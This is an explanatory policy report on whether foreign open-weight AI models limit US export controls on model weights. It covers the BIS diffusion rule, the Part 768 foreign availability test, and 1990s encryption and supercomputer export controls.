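# Foreign availability of open-weight AI models as a limit on export controls on model weights

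## Model weights and the US export control system

Foreign availability is the principle in export law that a government gains little by blocking a product's export if the buyer can get a comparable one elsewhere. The principle complicates export controls on AI because some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models for anyone to download, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers. The US government has tried to stop those American models from reaching adversaries, but the effect of such a control depends partly on which models adversaries can already download for free.

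Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Cremean considers AI a natural subject for these controls because a model made in the United States can strengthen a rival's military and industry as well as America's.

### What the weights are

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of arithmetic steps. Engineers call the arrangement of those steps the architecture. The weights are numbers used in the steps that determine how much each one counts. Before training, the weights carry no information and the program produces nonsense. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of data through the program while an optimization algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The result is a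 file containing the trained weights, from a few billion to more than a trillion in current models. That file and the architecture together make up the working model.

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, explains why the US government is concerned about model weights. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The rule argues that weights are harder to reproduce than a model's other components. Developers often publish their architectures and supporting code, and a competent rival can reverse-engineer much of the rest. Without a copy of the weights, however, a rival must train its own, which for the most advanced models takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more.

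The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights file and sells access to the model through an application or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The customer never holds the file, and the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. If the developer instead posts the file on a public website, the model is open-weight. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model unmonitored on their own hardware and alter it by further training (fine-tuning).

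BIS saw benefits in releasing model weights openly. Small research groups can study an open-weight model's safety and work on defences against cyberattacks, and BIS noted that small firms had built many of the best translation applications on such models. By contrast, according to BIS, only three groups can use a closed-weight model's capabilities: the original developer, those who make a deal with the developer or with a company deploying the model, and thieves who have stolen the weights.

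A developer that publishes model weights can later take down its own page, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's disks, which work as well as the original. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) starts from this loss of control. A developer also loses control of a closed-weight model if its weights are stolen. BIS contrasted weights with chips, which Chinese companies had reportedly been buying through subsidiaries in third countries. Smugglers have to buy and move every chip, whereas someone who steals a set of weights once can instantly send copies anywhere in the world.

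### How the control system works

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress authorized the President to regulate exports and directed him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the audit office of Congress, Commerce writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), maintains a list of controlled items called the Commerce Control List, and can require a license before anyone exports an item on it. Commerce also investigates civil and criminal violations.

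An exporter first has to determine whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over an item. In *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR), BIS claims authority over everything located in the United States, all items of US origin wherever they are, and some foreign-made goods, if they contain enough controlled American content or were made with specified American technology or software. Lawyers describe these items as "subject to the EAR", which means only that BIS could regulate them. A great many are exported without a license.

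Whether an item needs a license depends largely on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. The diffusion rule added 4E091, which classed the weights of certain closed-weight models as computer technology. Items subject to the EAR that no entry describes fall under EAR99, and exporters mostly need no license for them unless the destination, recipient or intended use is prohibited.

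Every entry also carries one or more reasons for control. National security controls cover items that could add significantly to another country's military potential. Regional stability controls rest on a looser foreign policy ground, roughly that the spread of an item could upset the balance of power in some part of the world. BIS also applies anti-terrorism controls to a handful of states. It controlled model weights for regional stability in every destination, and also for anti-terrorism in Iran, Syria and North Korea. The reason for control affects which exceptions exporters can use. When BIS placed certain chips under a worldwide regional stability control in the diffusion rule, their exporters lost an older exception that is available only for items controlled on national security grounds.

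An exporter who needs a license applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a policy it has already announced. Under a "presumption of approval", BIS normally grants the license unless it finds a problem. Under a "presumption of denial", it normally refuses unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. The policy usually depends on the destination. China, for instance, is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, and receives the strictest treatment.

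A license exception lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a license. BIS created one for model weights that covered companies headquartered in the United States and 18 allied or friendly places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. These companies could hold the weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, provided they had specific security measures in place against theft and diversion (the passing of an item to someone the control was meant to exclude).

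The entry for model weights, 4E091, is no longer on the list. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that this removed the entry. Unpublished weights on an American company's servers are still subject to the EAR, however, and BIS can require a license by writing to a single company, as it did to the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026.

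### The exclusion of published items

With a few exceptions, "published" technology and software are not subject to the EAR, so exporting them does not require a BIS license. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* applies the term to unclassified technology or software that has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include open libraries, conferences that the interested public can attend, and posting on internet sites available to the public. An ordinary open-weight release fits the last example well, but a download that forbade recipients to pass the file on would be a harder case.

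When BIS requires a license to export a model's weights, a developer that sends the file to one customer in Brazil without permission breaks the law, but if the same developer posts the file for anyone to download, it counts as published and the control no longer applies. BIS accepted this result in the diffusion rule, where it described leaving open-weight models free of licensing as consistent with its general practice. The exclusion for published material makes some sense, because a license requirement on something anyone can already download would burden law-abiding exporters and hardly anyone else. But it depends only on whether the public has access, regardless of how dangerous the material is.

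BIS has nonetheless made exceptions. Published encryption software stays subject to the EAR until it meets further conditions. Files posted online that a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver also stay subject to the EAR. The firearm exception is perhaps the closer parallel to model weights, because those files can also be used directly by someone with little skill. As of August 2026, the regulation contained no such exception for model weights.

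### Exports that never leave the country

BIS treats a shipment or transmission out of the United States as an export, and this includes uploading a file to a server in another country. Sending unclassified data abroad is not an export if the sender protects it with strong end-to-end encryption and does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country, and if no third party gets the means to decrypt it. Giving someone the key, knowing that this will release the contents to them, requires the same authorization as giving them the contents. For weights, this exception helps more with storage and transport than with use, because a computer ordinarily has to decrypt a model to run it.

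An export can also occur within the United States. When someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, BIS treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also includes foreign companies. A release can happen through conversation or by letting the person inspect something that reveals the technology.

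The deemed export doctrine could have heavily burdened AI laboratories, which employ many foreign nationals. On the ordinary reading, a laboratory exports model weights to China when an engineer from Shanghai on a work visa opens the directory containing them. In the diffusion rule, BIS waived the deemed export requirement for people employed by companies headquartered in the United States or in one of the 18 favoured places.

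What counts as a release is less settled when no file is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, treats direct access to weights as probably a release of technology. The essay is much more doubtful that querying a hosted model counts as one, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. In the diffusion rule, BIS had placed no new restrictions on access through applications or APIs.

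### Why cyber capability is a reason to control weights

BIS gave several security reasons for controlling weights, including the risk that models could help with chemical and biological weapons and with mass surveillance. It referred throughout to offensive cyber operations, meaning attacks on other people's computer systems. The agency relied on a February 2024 threat assessment by the Director of National Intelligence to argue that AI models could support powerful operations of this kind. It added that someone with direct access to the weights might build AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves, capable of advanced cyberattacks.

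Developers of advanced models typically build in technical measures that help stop a chatbot or an API from assisting with dangerous tasks, such as BIS's example of developing cyber weapons. A customer with API access might still attempt these tasks, but BIS's case for controlling the weights rests partly on the safeguards being easier to remove for someone who holds them. That person can retrain the model until it stops refusing, on a machine the developer cannot monitor, and the developer has no account to suspend.

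Model weights are also easy to copy. Ordinary computers can store and transmit them, and after one leak it would be difficult to stop them from spreading further. BIS called the potential risk from even one case of diversion "extreme", giving the example of a terrorist organization that obtains the weights of an advanced model and so gains, perhaps permanently, all of its capabilities. BIS therefore adopted a policy of presumptive denial for most of the world.

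This evidence is somewhat thin. BIS cited government experts' assessments of what models might become able to do, but it reported no test in which a model had carried out an attack. Its reasoning also applies to foreign and open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model without having to steal it, then strip its safeguards and copy it just as easily.

Suppose an American company has a closed-weight model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A bank in Brazil wants a copy on its own servers to test its defences. BIS refuses the license out of concern that a hostile intelligence service will steal the file from the bank. Some months later, a developer in China publishes the weights of a model that seems about as good. The bank downloads it, and presumably the intelligence service does too. Export law's test for such situations is whether the foreign item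 is available in fact, from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. The American file is still in the United States, but it is unclear what the refusal has kept from the intelligence service, or for how long.

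## The legal test for foreign availability

Export law had a test for situations like the Brazilian bank's decades before anyone published a large AI model. After the Second World War, American officials recognised that export controls meant to protect the country's military security would fail if only the United States applied them and the goods were freely available elsewhere, according to a history from the US National Academies. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee (COCOM) to run a joint embargo.

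Congress later made foreign availability a limit on the executive branch's power to control exports. Under section 5(f) of the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, as amended, the Secretary of Commerce had to keep reviewing whether adversaries could get controlled goods and technology from outside the United States. If they could get a sufficient quantity of comparable quality to make a license requirement ineffective, the Secretary could no longer require a license while the foreign supply lasted, unless the President decided to keep the control in place.

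Controls that the United States imposed alone could expire even sooner. Under a 1988 amendment described in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a unilateral national security control expired after six months unless the Secretary determined that no foreign availability existed. It could last up to another year if the President was negotiating for other countries to adopt it too.

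The detailed procedure is in Part 768 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which was still in force in June 2026.

### The four criteria

The Secretary can lift a control on an American item only if its foreign equivalent meets four criteria. One is that the foreign item must be available-in-fact to the country in question, which under Part 768 means that it is produced there or that the country can obtain it from a third country. For friendly destinations, BIS ordinarily disregards items that a buyer could get only under a license from a government that cooperates with the United States on controls. Under the 1979 Act, however, a foreign government's listing of an item as controlled was not by itself credible evidence that it controlled the item effectively.

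The item must also come from a non-US source, defined as a person located outside US jurisdiction. BIS asks claimants how much the foreign product relies on US technology and parts, presumably because the US government may be able to cut off the supply of a product that depends on them.

Sufficient quantity means enough to keep the American control from achieving its purpose. For "controlled countries", a list of 25 current and former communist states, it means enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would not contribute significantly to its military potential. A few foreign prototypes would not usually be enough. The list includes China, Russia and North Korea, but also Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have belonged to NATO since 2004. BIS last amended these definitions in 1997.

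Comparable quality is the hardest criterion to apply. The foreign item must have the characteristics specified in the American item's entry on the Commerce Control List. It must also resemble the American item in key respects, including function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, and in "any other attribute relevant to the purpose for which the control was placed". An official therefore has to know why the control exists before judging whether a foreign item is comparable.

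### From a claim to the lifting of a control

Any party may ask BIS to assess whether it should remove a control. An exporter who is denied a license may also request an assessment for that license within 90 days of the denial. Technical advisory committees, which bring together industry and government experts, can certify that an item is available to a controlled country. The Secretary can also begin an assessment without a request.

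A claimant has to name the foreign products and their makers, compare their performance with the American item's, and estimate production and demand. BIS accepts evidence such as manufacturers' catalogues, trade articles, photographs and eyewitness accounts, but usually wants several types for each criterion. Once it accepts a claim, it announces the assessment publicly and seeks information from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. The Secretary then has four months to decide and another month to notify the claimant and send the result for publication. The deadline for a decision on a committee's certification is 90 days, but there is no deadline for an assessment that the Secretary begins.

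Part 768 is weaker than the 1979 Act in three ways. Under the Act, the four-month period began when an applicant's allegation arrived, but under Part 768 it begins when BIS decides that the evidence justifies an assessment. Part 768 also omits two of the Act's provisions. One required the Secretary to accept an applicant's reasonably supported written claims unless reliable evidence contradicted them. The other barred the government from requiring a license for the item if the Secretary missed the deadline for publishing a result.

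The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this procedure in 2014 to assess plasma etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into chips. In July, SEMI, an industry association, claimed that Chinese firms were making machines as good as the American ones that needed a license for China. In its *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), published that September, BIS asked for evidence on machines that could produce features of 65 nanometres or less while etching evenly across the wafer, including model names, production and export figures, and test results. BIS staff then visited a Chinese manufacturer and a chip factory that was using a Chinese machine.

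BIS concluded that the equipment met all four criteria, and the Under Secretary agreed. The determination appeared in the Federal Register (2015) in February, almost seven months after the claim. The equipment stayed on the control list at first because the United States had agreed to that control with other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group that succeeded COCOM. BIS asked the State Department to propose that the group remove the control. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the equipment eligible for a license exception for civilian users.

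The SEMI case is fairly good evidence that the test can work. An outsider brought a claim, officials checked it on site, and exporters got some relief within a year. But the machines had measurable specifications that did not change during the assessment, and Wassenaar Arrangement members had already agreed on which ones mattered.

### The President's override

Even when a finding of foreign availability meets every criterion, the President can use a "national security override" to keep the control after determining that its absence would harm national security. Under Part 768, the head of any agency may recommend this step after an ordinary assessment. BIS must then publish the finding, the President's decision, a short statement of the reasons and an estimate of the economic cost.

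A President who uses the override must also try to end the foreign supply by actively negotiating with the governments of the countries it comes from. The override lasts six months, and the President can extend it by up to 12 months after certifying to Congress that the talks are progressing and that lifting the control would still be harmful. If the foreign supply remains when the negotiations end, BIS must remove the license requirement for the destinations it assessed.

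This arrangement works for a factory that keeps shipping new machines, since its government can order it to stop, but it is poorly suited to published weights. If Beijing forbade a Chinese developer to publish its next model, copies of the last one would stay in circulation. An override could keep controls on a comparable American model for up to 18 months, but negotiators could do little in that time about the weights that prompted the finding.

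A neglected part of the 1979 Act would have suited model weights better, because negotiations over weights need to happen before release. It required prompt negotiations whenever the President had reason to believe that an item might become available to adversaries and that talks could prevent it.

### What force the test has now

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, set out as amended in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), repealed most of the 1979 Act, including all of section 5. Part 768 is still valid because a transitional provision, also in the U.S. Code, keeps existing export regulations in effect until the government changes or revokes them. BIS has never updated the part's legal basis, so it still cites sections 5(f) and 5(h) of the old Act, the repealed provisions that had required the Secretary to follow the procedure.

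Congress kept the underlying idea as a statement of policy. In section 4811(6) of the U.S. Code, it declared that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective at keeping those items from end users, and that the government should therefore limit such controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. Almost any control is meant to protect some such interest, so an official could easily satisfy this provision.

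Section 4813(a)(6) requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in quantities that make the control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", which could mean removing the American control or persuading other governments to adopt it. This duty covers every item controlled under the 2018 Act, whatever the reason for control. But Congress did not say who may start an assessment or how long it may take, and it did not require the Secretary to lift an ineffective control.

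Congress dealt separately with "emerging and foundational technologies" in section 4817, which directs the President to run an interagency process to identify technologies essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect American development, and whether the control would effectively limit the technology's spread abroad. If the State Department proposes a control to an international group and the group has not adopted it within three years, officials may decide whether national security concerns justify keeping the control unilaterally. Section 4817 specifies no automatic expiry even after those three years, a large change from the 1988 amendment, which ended most unilateral national security controls after six months unless officials could justify them.

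An exporter can still file a claim. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance*, which was online in December 2025, invites exporters who are losing business to foreign suppliers to do so and cites the etching assessment as an example. But BIS decides whether the evidence is enough to begin an assessment, and returns claims it finds unsupported. A claimant who loses can appeal within the Commerce Department, though nobody can appeal a presidential override.

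An exporter can request a review but probably cannot force BIS to conduct one. In section 4821 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted most functions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on public rulemaking and judicial review. Exporters therefore lack the usual way to ask a court to order a delayed decision or overturn an unreasonable one, though a judge might still hear a few narrower claims, such as one that an official violated the Constitution. The exemption also lets BIS amend or abolish Part 768 without first asking for public comment.

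### A control that the test did not cover

Nobody could have used Part 768 against the diffusion rule's control on weights. The procedure applies only to national security controls, and BIS controlled the weights, under ECCN 4E091, for regional stability and anti-terrorism reasons. BIS also excludes encryption products that moved from the munitions list to Commerce in 1996 from Part 768. If an item is under both national security and foreign policy controls, a finding of foreign availability removes only the national security controls, and the Secretary can still refuse a license on foreign policy grounds.

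Foreign policy controls can reasonably be treated differently because they can serve their purpose even when foreign substitutes exist. The National Academies observed in 1991 that governments deny exports, or offer to restore them, to gain political leverage. Refusing to sell police equipment to an abusive regime can express disapproval even if the regime buys the equipment elsewhere.

But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled weights to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries, not to express disapproval. Foreign supply matters as much to that purpose as it does to a control labelled "national security". Yet exporters had a procedure for raising the issue only if BIS chose that label. Section 4813(a)(6) of the 2018 Act is not limited to national security controls and might have closed this gap, but Part 768 still covers only those controls.

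### Applying the criteria to a downloadable model

Officials could still use the four criteria as a guide, and two of them are easy to apply to the Chinese model that the Brazilian bank downloaded. The model is available-in-fact to China because a developer produced it there, and to Brazil because anyone there can download it. Its source is non-US if the developer is outside US jurisdiction. Hosting the file on an American website should not change that, since the definition concerns the supplier's location, though BIS might ask how much the developer relied on American technology.

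Under the source criterion, Part 768 would ignore an equally capable model published by an American company, because it did not come from abroad. Yet a hostile intelligence service could download that model instead, so a control on closed-weight models would achieve as little as it would after a foreign release. Foreign availability is too narrow a concept for weights if the concern is what an adversary can already obtain.

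Model weights easily meet the quantity requirement. Part 768 suggests proving quantity with evidence of serial production, inventories or spare factory capacity, but one copy of a model can supply every computer in a country. However, a military that wants to run thousands of AI agents at once to search for software flaws also needs many advanced chips, which the United States restricts separately.

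This shortage of chips is a weak reason to say that the foreign weights fail the quantity criterion, because the American weights would need chips too. If China has only enough hardware to run a hundred copies of either model, withholding the American weights doesn't change how many copies it can run. The argument is stronger if the American model is so much more efficient that the same hardware could run a thousand copies of it, but that is a difference in quality.

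The file's small size causes a different problem for an applicant challenging a license denial. If the Secretary approves the license because of foreign availability, the approval covers only the items, countries and quantities in the application. The Secretary must also refuse if the approval would itself make the control ineffective. A limit on machines may still work with an exception for ten of them, but no shipment of weights is comparably small, because the bank's single copy contains everything a thief would need. If BIS considers theft likely, it could refuse every such challenge unless the foreign model is already good enough to make the theft unimportant.

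The test then depends on comparable quality, which Part 768 defines in a way that suits AI models poorly. A foreign item must first have the characteristics listed in the American item's control list entry. For the etching machines, those characteristics described performance, such as the size of the features they could make. ECCN 4E091 instead covered models according to the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a Chinese developer uses better methods to match an American model's cyber skills with a tenth of the computation. Under a literal reading of Part 768, the Chinese model would not be comparable, even though an attacker could do the same damage with it.

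BIS would do better to start with the purpose of the control. If the purpose is to deny adversaries help with cyberattacks, BIS should compare how well the two models find and exploit software flaws. Scores on law exams or general conversation are weak evidence of that ability. Because an adversary can train open weights further on examples of attacks, testing the foreign model only as released could understate the danger.

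Such a comparison would in some ways be easier than the one for etching machines. BIS's examples of useful evidence include a sample of the foreign item and an independent laboratory's evaluation. Anyone can obtain the foreign model, and a laboratory could test both models with the same tools on the same set of vulnerable programs without visiting a factory in China.

Regulators would have to decide how closely a foreign model must match the American one, which depends on what the control is supposed to accomplish. Congress's policy in the U.S. Code includes controlling items that could help someone seriously disrupt critical infrastructure and preserving America's "qualitative military superiority". Imagine that the American model breaks into 80 of 100 test networks and the Chinese model into 60. For a criminal group that wants to shut down a poorly defended hospital, the Chinese model may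 be sufficient, in which case withholding the American one prevents little. For an intelligence service attacking well-defended targets, the other 20 networks could be the ones that matter, though the gap may shrink if the attacker can afford to run the weaker model many more times.

Slow assessments are a further difficulty. The etching assessment took about five months from the opening notice to the determination, and developers may release stronger models in that time. A finding that two models are comparable may be correct but of little use for judging the latest American model. When the Secretary lifts a national security control because of foreign availability, Part 768 also removes the control from similar American items with lower technical specifications. Applied to weights, this rule would let officials set a moving threshold at the level of the best foreign open-weight model, instead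 of assessing each American model separately.

### How much discretion officials should have

A test can be strict with officials, by forcing them to lift a control once someone has proved foreign availability, or with exporters, by demanding a lot of proof first. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued for strict standards of proof in its Cold War paper *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*. Congress took the other approach in section 5(f), which included deadlines and a presumption in favour of applicants.

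The first argument for binding officials is that, under a useless control, American companies lose sales to foreign suppliers while the adversary still gets what it wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* describes a long-running dispute between people who think such economic harm can itself weaken national security and people who think security concerns must come first. Officials also have little incentive to look for foreign substitutes, because they will be blamed if they lift a control and an attack follows, but few people notice when a control has stopped working. Requiring officials to publish a finding by a deadline would make that failure harder to overlook.

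Supporters of discretion can reply that some of the best evidence is secret and that measured scores may miss what an attacker cares about. Mistakes about weights can also be unusually harmful. Under Part 768, BIS can revisit a finding if the foreign supply disappears, and a renewed control on a machine would at least stop further sales. If BIS wrongly decides that a Chinese model is as good as an American one and licenses the American weights, restoring the control cannot undo the first theft. A wrong refusal loses the developer a sale and leaves the bank with a worse defence for a while, which is serious but easier to repair.

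This is a good reason to require strong evidence that the models are comparable, particularly in the capability that worries BIS, but it does little to justify letting officials skip the assessment. Testing a published model is a small burden compared with the controls at stake, and BIS could keep sensitive results secret while publishing its conclusion. Current law leaves the decision whether to assess almost entirely to BIS, because Part 768 excludes controls like the one on weights and exporters have little chance of getting a court to order an assessment.

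## Encryption and computer controls in the 1990s

During the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and fast computers, both of which were spreading quickly abroad. By early 2002 it had dropped most of its limits on commercial encryption and raised its performance limit for computers almost a thousandfold. All sides argued about foreign supply, but the formal foreign availability test played almost no part in either change.

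### The limits on encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, a string of bits that the recipient needs to unscramble the message. An eavesdropper who knows the method can try every possible key, but each additional bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and no computer can try every 128-bit key.

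Until late 1996 the State Department licensed encryption exports as munitions. The limit on key length was 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. President Clinton then moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which let manufacturers export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan to add key recovery. Key recovery stores a spare key so that officials with legal authority can read encrypted messages.

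The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) put these products under combined national security and foreign policy controls in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Exporters could normally ask for a foreign availability assessment of items under national security controls. However, Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), had already said that the 1979 Act's foreign availability provisions would not apply to the transferred products.

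He reasoned that exports could harm national security and foreign policy "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that the government could not argue the facts in public or in court without revealing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products in a particular case but did not have to act on the findings. The Bureau of Industry and Security still had the exclusion in its rules, at section 768.1(b), in May 2026.

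Clinton did not explain how an export could do harm if the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere, but the reasoning was probably that an intelligence agency cares about what most of its targets actually use. In 1996 foreign officials could buy strong encryption from a European company, but many would not have bothered. If American companies had built it into their browsers and email programs, the same officials would have used it automatically. A joint study by Commerce and the National Security Agency that year supports this argument, since it found that American software still dominated world markets.

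The words "appear to be" suggest a further worry. The same study noted that foreign products labelled as using DES, the US government's 56-bit encryption standard, might be less secure than their makers claimed. If American codebreakers knew of a flaw in a foreign product, officials giving an honest public assessment would have had to describe the product as inferior, and its users might have stopped relying on it. This is a decent reason to keep some evidence secret, but a weaker reason to abolish the duty to review, since officials could have assessed the products in private.

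### Counting the foreign products

The most detailed evidence on foreign supply came from a survey at George Washington University. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The list included Russia, India and Iran but not mainland China. At least 167 of the products used algorithms stronger than DES, such as Triple DES or the Swiss-developed IDEA.

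The researchers found most of the new products by searching the web. They judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average, based on products that a security company's laboratory had bought or downloaded over the years, but they reported no systematic tests. The number of products is also weak evidence of how many people used them. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the work. Still, the basic finding that a determined buyer could get strong encryption abroad seems sound.

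Some foreign companies profited from the American export limits. Export versions of US browsers had only 40-bit encryption, so Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold software that routed a browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption program. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get from Netscape or Microsoft. By 1998 it had half the European market, according to a Commerce Department advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. The committee also complained that foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that every American product had a back door. The controls were probably helping to create the foreign supply that undermined them, though nobody had measured by how much.

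Critics such as Wolfe, in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, called US export controls on encryption futile because strong products were readily available overseas. The government replied that controls could still work because most foreign producers were in friendly countries and a few large companies supplied much of the world's encryption. The National Research Council had taken a middle position in 1996. Its committee, whose members came from law, intelligence and computer science, thought that widespread encryption was inevitable and on balance good. It recommended letting companies export DES and gradually relaxing the other controls without eliminating them.

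### Bernstein, Junger and the relaxation of 2000

Two academics challenged the export controls, arguing that requiring a license to publish source code violated the First Amendment. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had designed. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department told Junger that he could export a printed book chapter containing such code without a license, but might need one to export the same chapter in electronic form.

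The government's answer was already in Clinton's executive order, which directed officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" and disregard any informational value. On this view, code on a disk is more like a machine than an article, because a computer can run it immediately.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. It held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants no adequate recourse to a court. The panel limited its ruling to source code like Bernstein's and declined to say that all software is expressive. The full court then withdrew the opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case. The larger panel never issued a decision because the government changed the rules first, and a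 district judge dismissed the case in 2003.

Junger won a narrower but more durable decision. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts should consider the code's function when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. The judges sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had since changed. Neither case therefore established whether the government could require a license to publish encryption code, or decided the status of software that only a machine can read.

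After the new rules took effect in January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. Anyone could post source code publicly without a review if they sent the government a copy or the web address. In October, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* ended the 30-day waiting period and the distinction between government and private buyers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

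The Ninth Circuit panel ruled in May 1999, the George Washington University survey appeared in June, and the White House announced the relaxation in September. These events are too close together to show which pressure mattered most, but the content of the rules is more informative. The provision on public source code met Bernstein's and Junger's complaint almost exactly, which suggests that litigation shaped it. The retail provision gave software companies what they had lobbied for, and foreign products were their best argument. The 56-bit limit had also become embarrassing. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours.

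### Raising the limit on computers

Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons and simulate aircraft, so the government required licenses for machines above a certain speed. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 it also sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The disputes were mostly about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

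*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the thresholds from 1992. The first two figures below predate the tiers, and the rest apply to civilian buyers in tier 3. Military buyers faced lower limits until August 2000.

| Announcement | License threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
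| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The October 1995 increase, which took effect in January 1996, relied heavily on a study by Seymour Goodman and two colleagues at Stanford University. They concluded that American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already "uncontrollable" and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. They reasoned that a model becomes uncontrollable after about two years on open sale, because the first owners start replacing it and the manufacturer no longer knows where the old machines go.

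GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence behind this conclusion. Goodman's team had not estimated what tracking the computers would cost, and thought there could be too many to track at anywhere from 200 to several thousand machines. The team also had not assessed what China or Russia could do with the machines, although the government had asked it to. Officials couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the limit for military buyers.

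GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report published the same day, assessed foreign availability as the 1979 Act defined it. American manufacturers said they had lost no tier 3 sales to foreign competitors. Two of the three big Japanese suppliers reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and only a German company reported selling any machines above 2,000 MTOPS there, and those were few. China and India built their own computers, but with American technology. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction.

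Commerce dismissed foreign availability as a "Cold War concept" and said the real issue was worldwide availability, regardless of who made the computers. GAO pointed out that in March of that year Commerce had told Congress that controls should be set above the level of foreign availability. In a press report that Nuri (1998) reposted to a mailing list, Goodman defended his study by saying it had focused on the availability of American-built systems.

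GAO asked whether China could buy a comparable computer from a supplier outside the United States, and the evidence suggests it mostly could not. Goodman asked instead whether the United States could keep track of its own exports. If it could not, banning direct sales to a Chinese laboratory would do little good, because the laboratory could get an American machine through a reseller. That is a good reason to relax a control, but the argument needs evidence about resale and smuggling, and the Stanford study offered hardly any.

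### Predictions, clusters and enforcement

The case for raising the limits grew stronger as ordinary components improved. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) noted that single processors from AMD and Motorola already exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers, and that the United States did not generally control exports of processors. Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Running a cluster was harder than building one, however, because operators had to schedule the work and move the data by hand. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that clusters were not comparable to a single fast machine.

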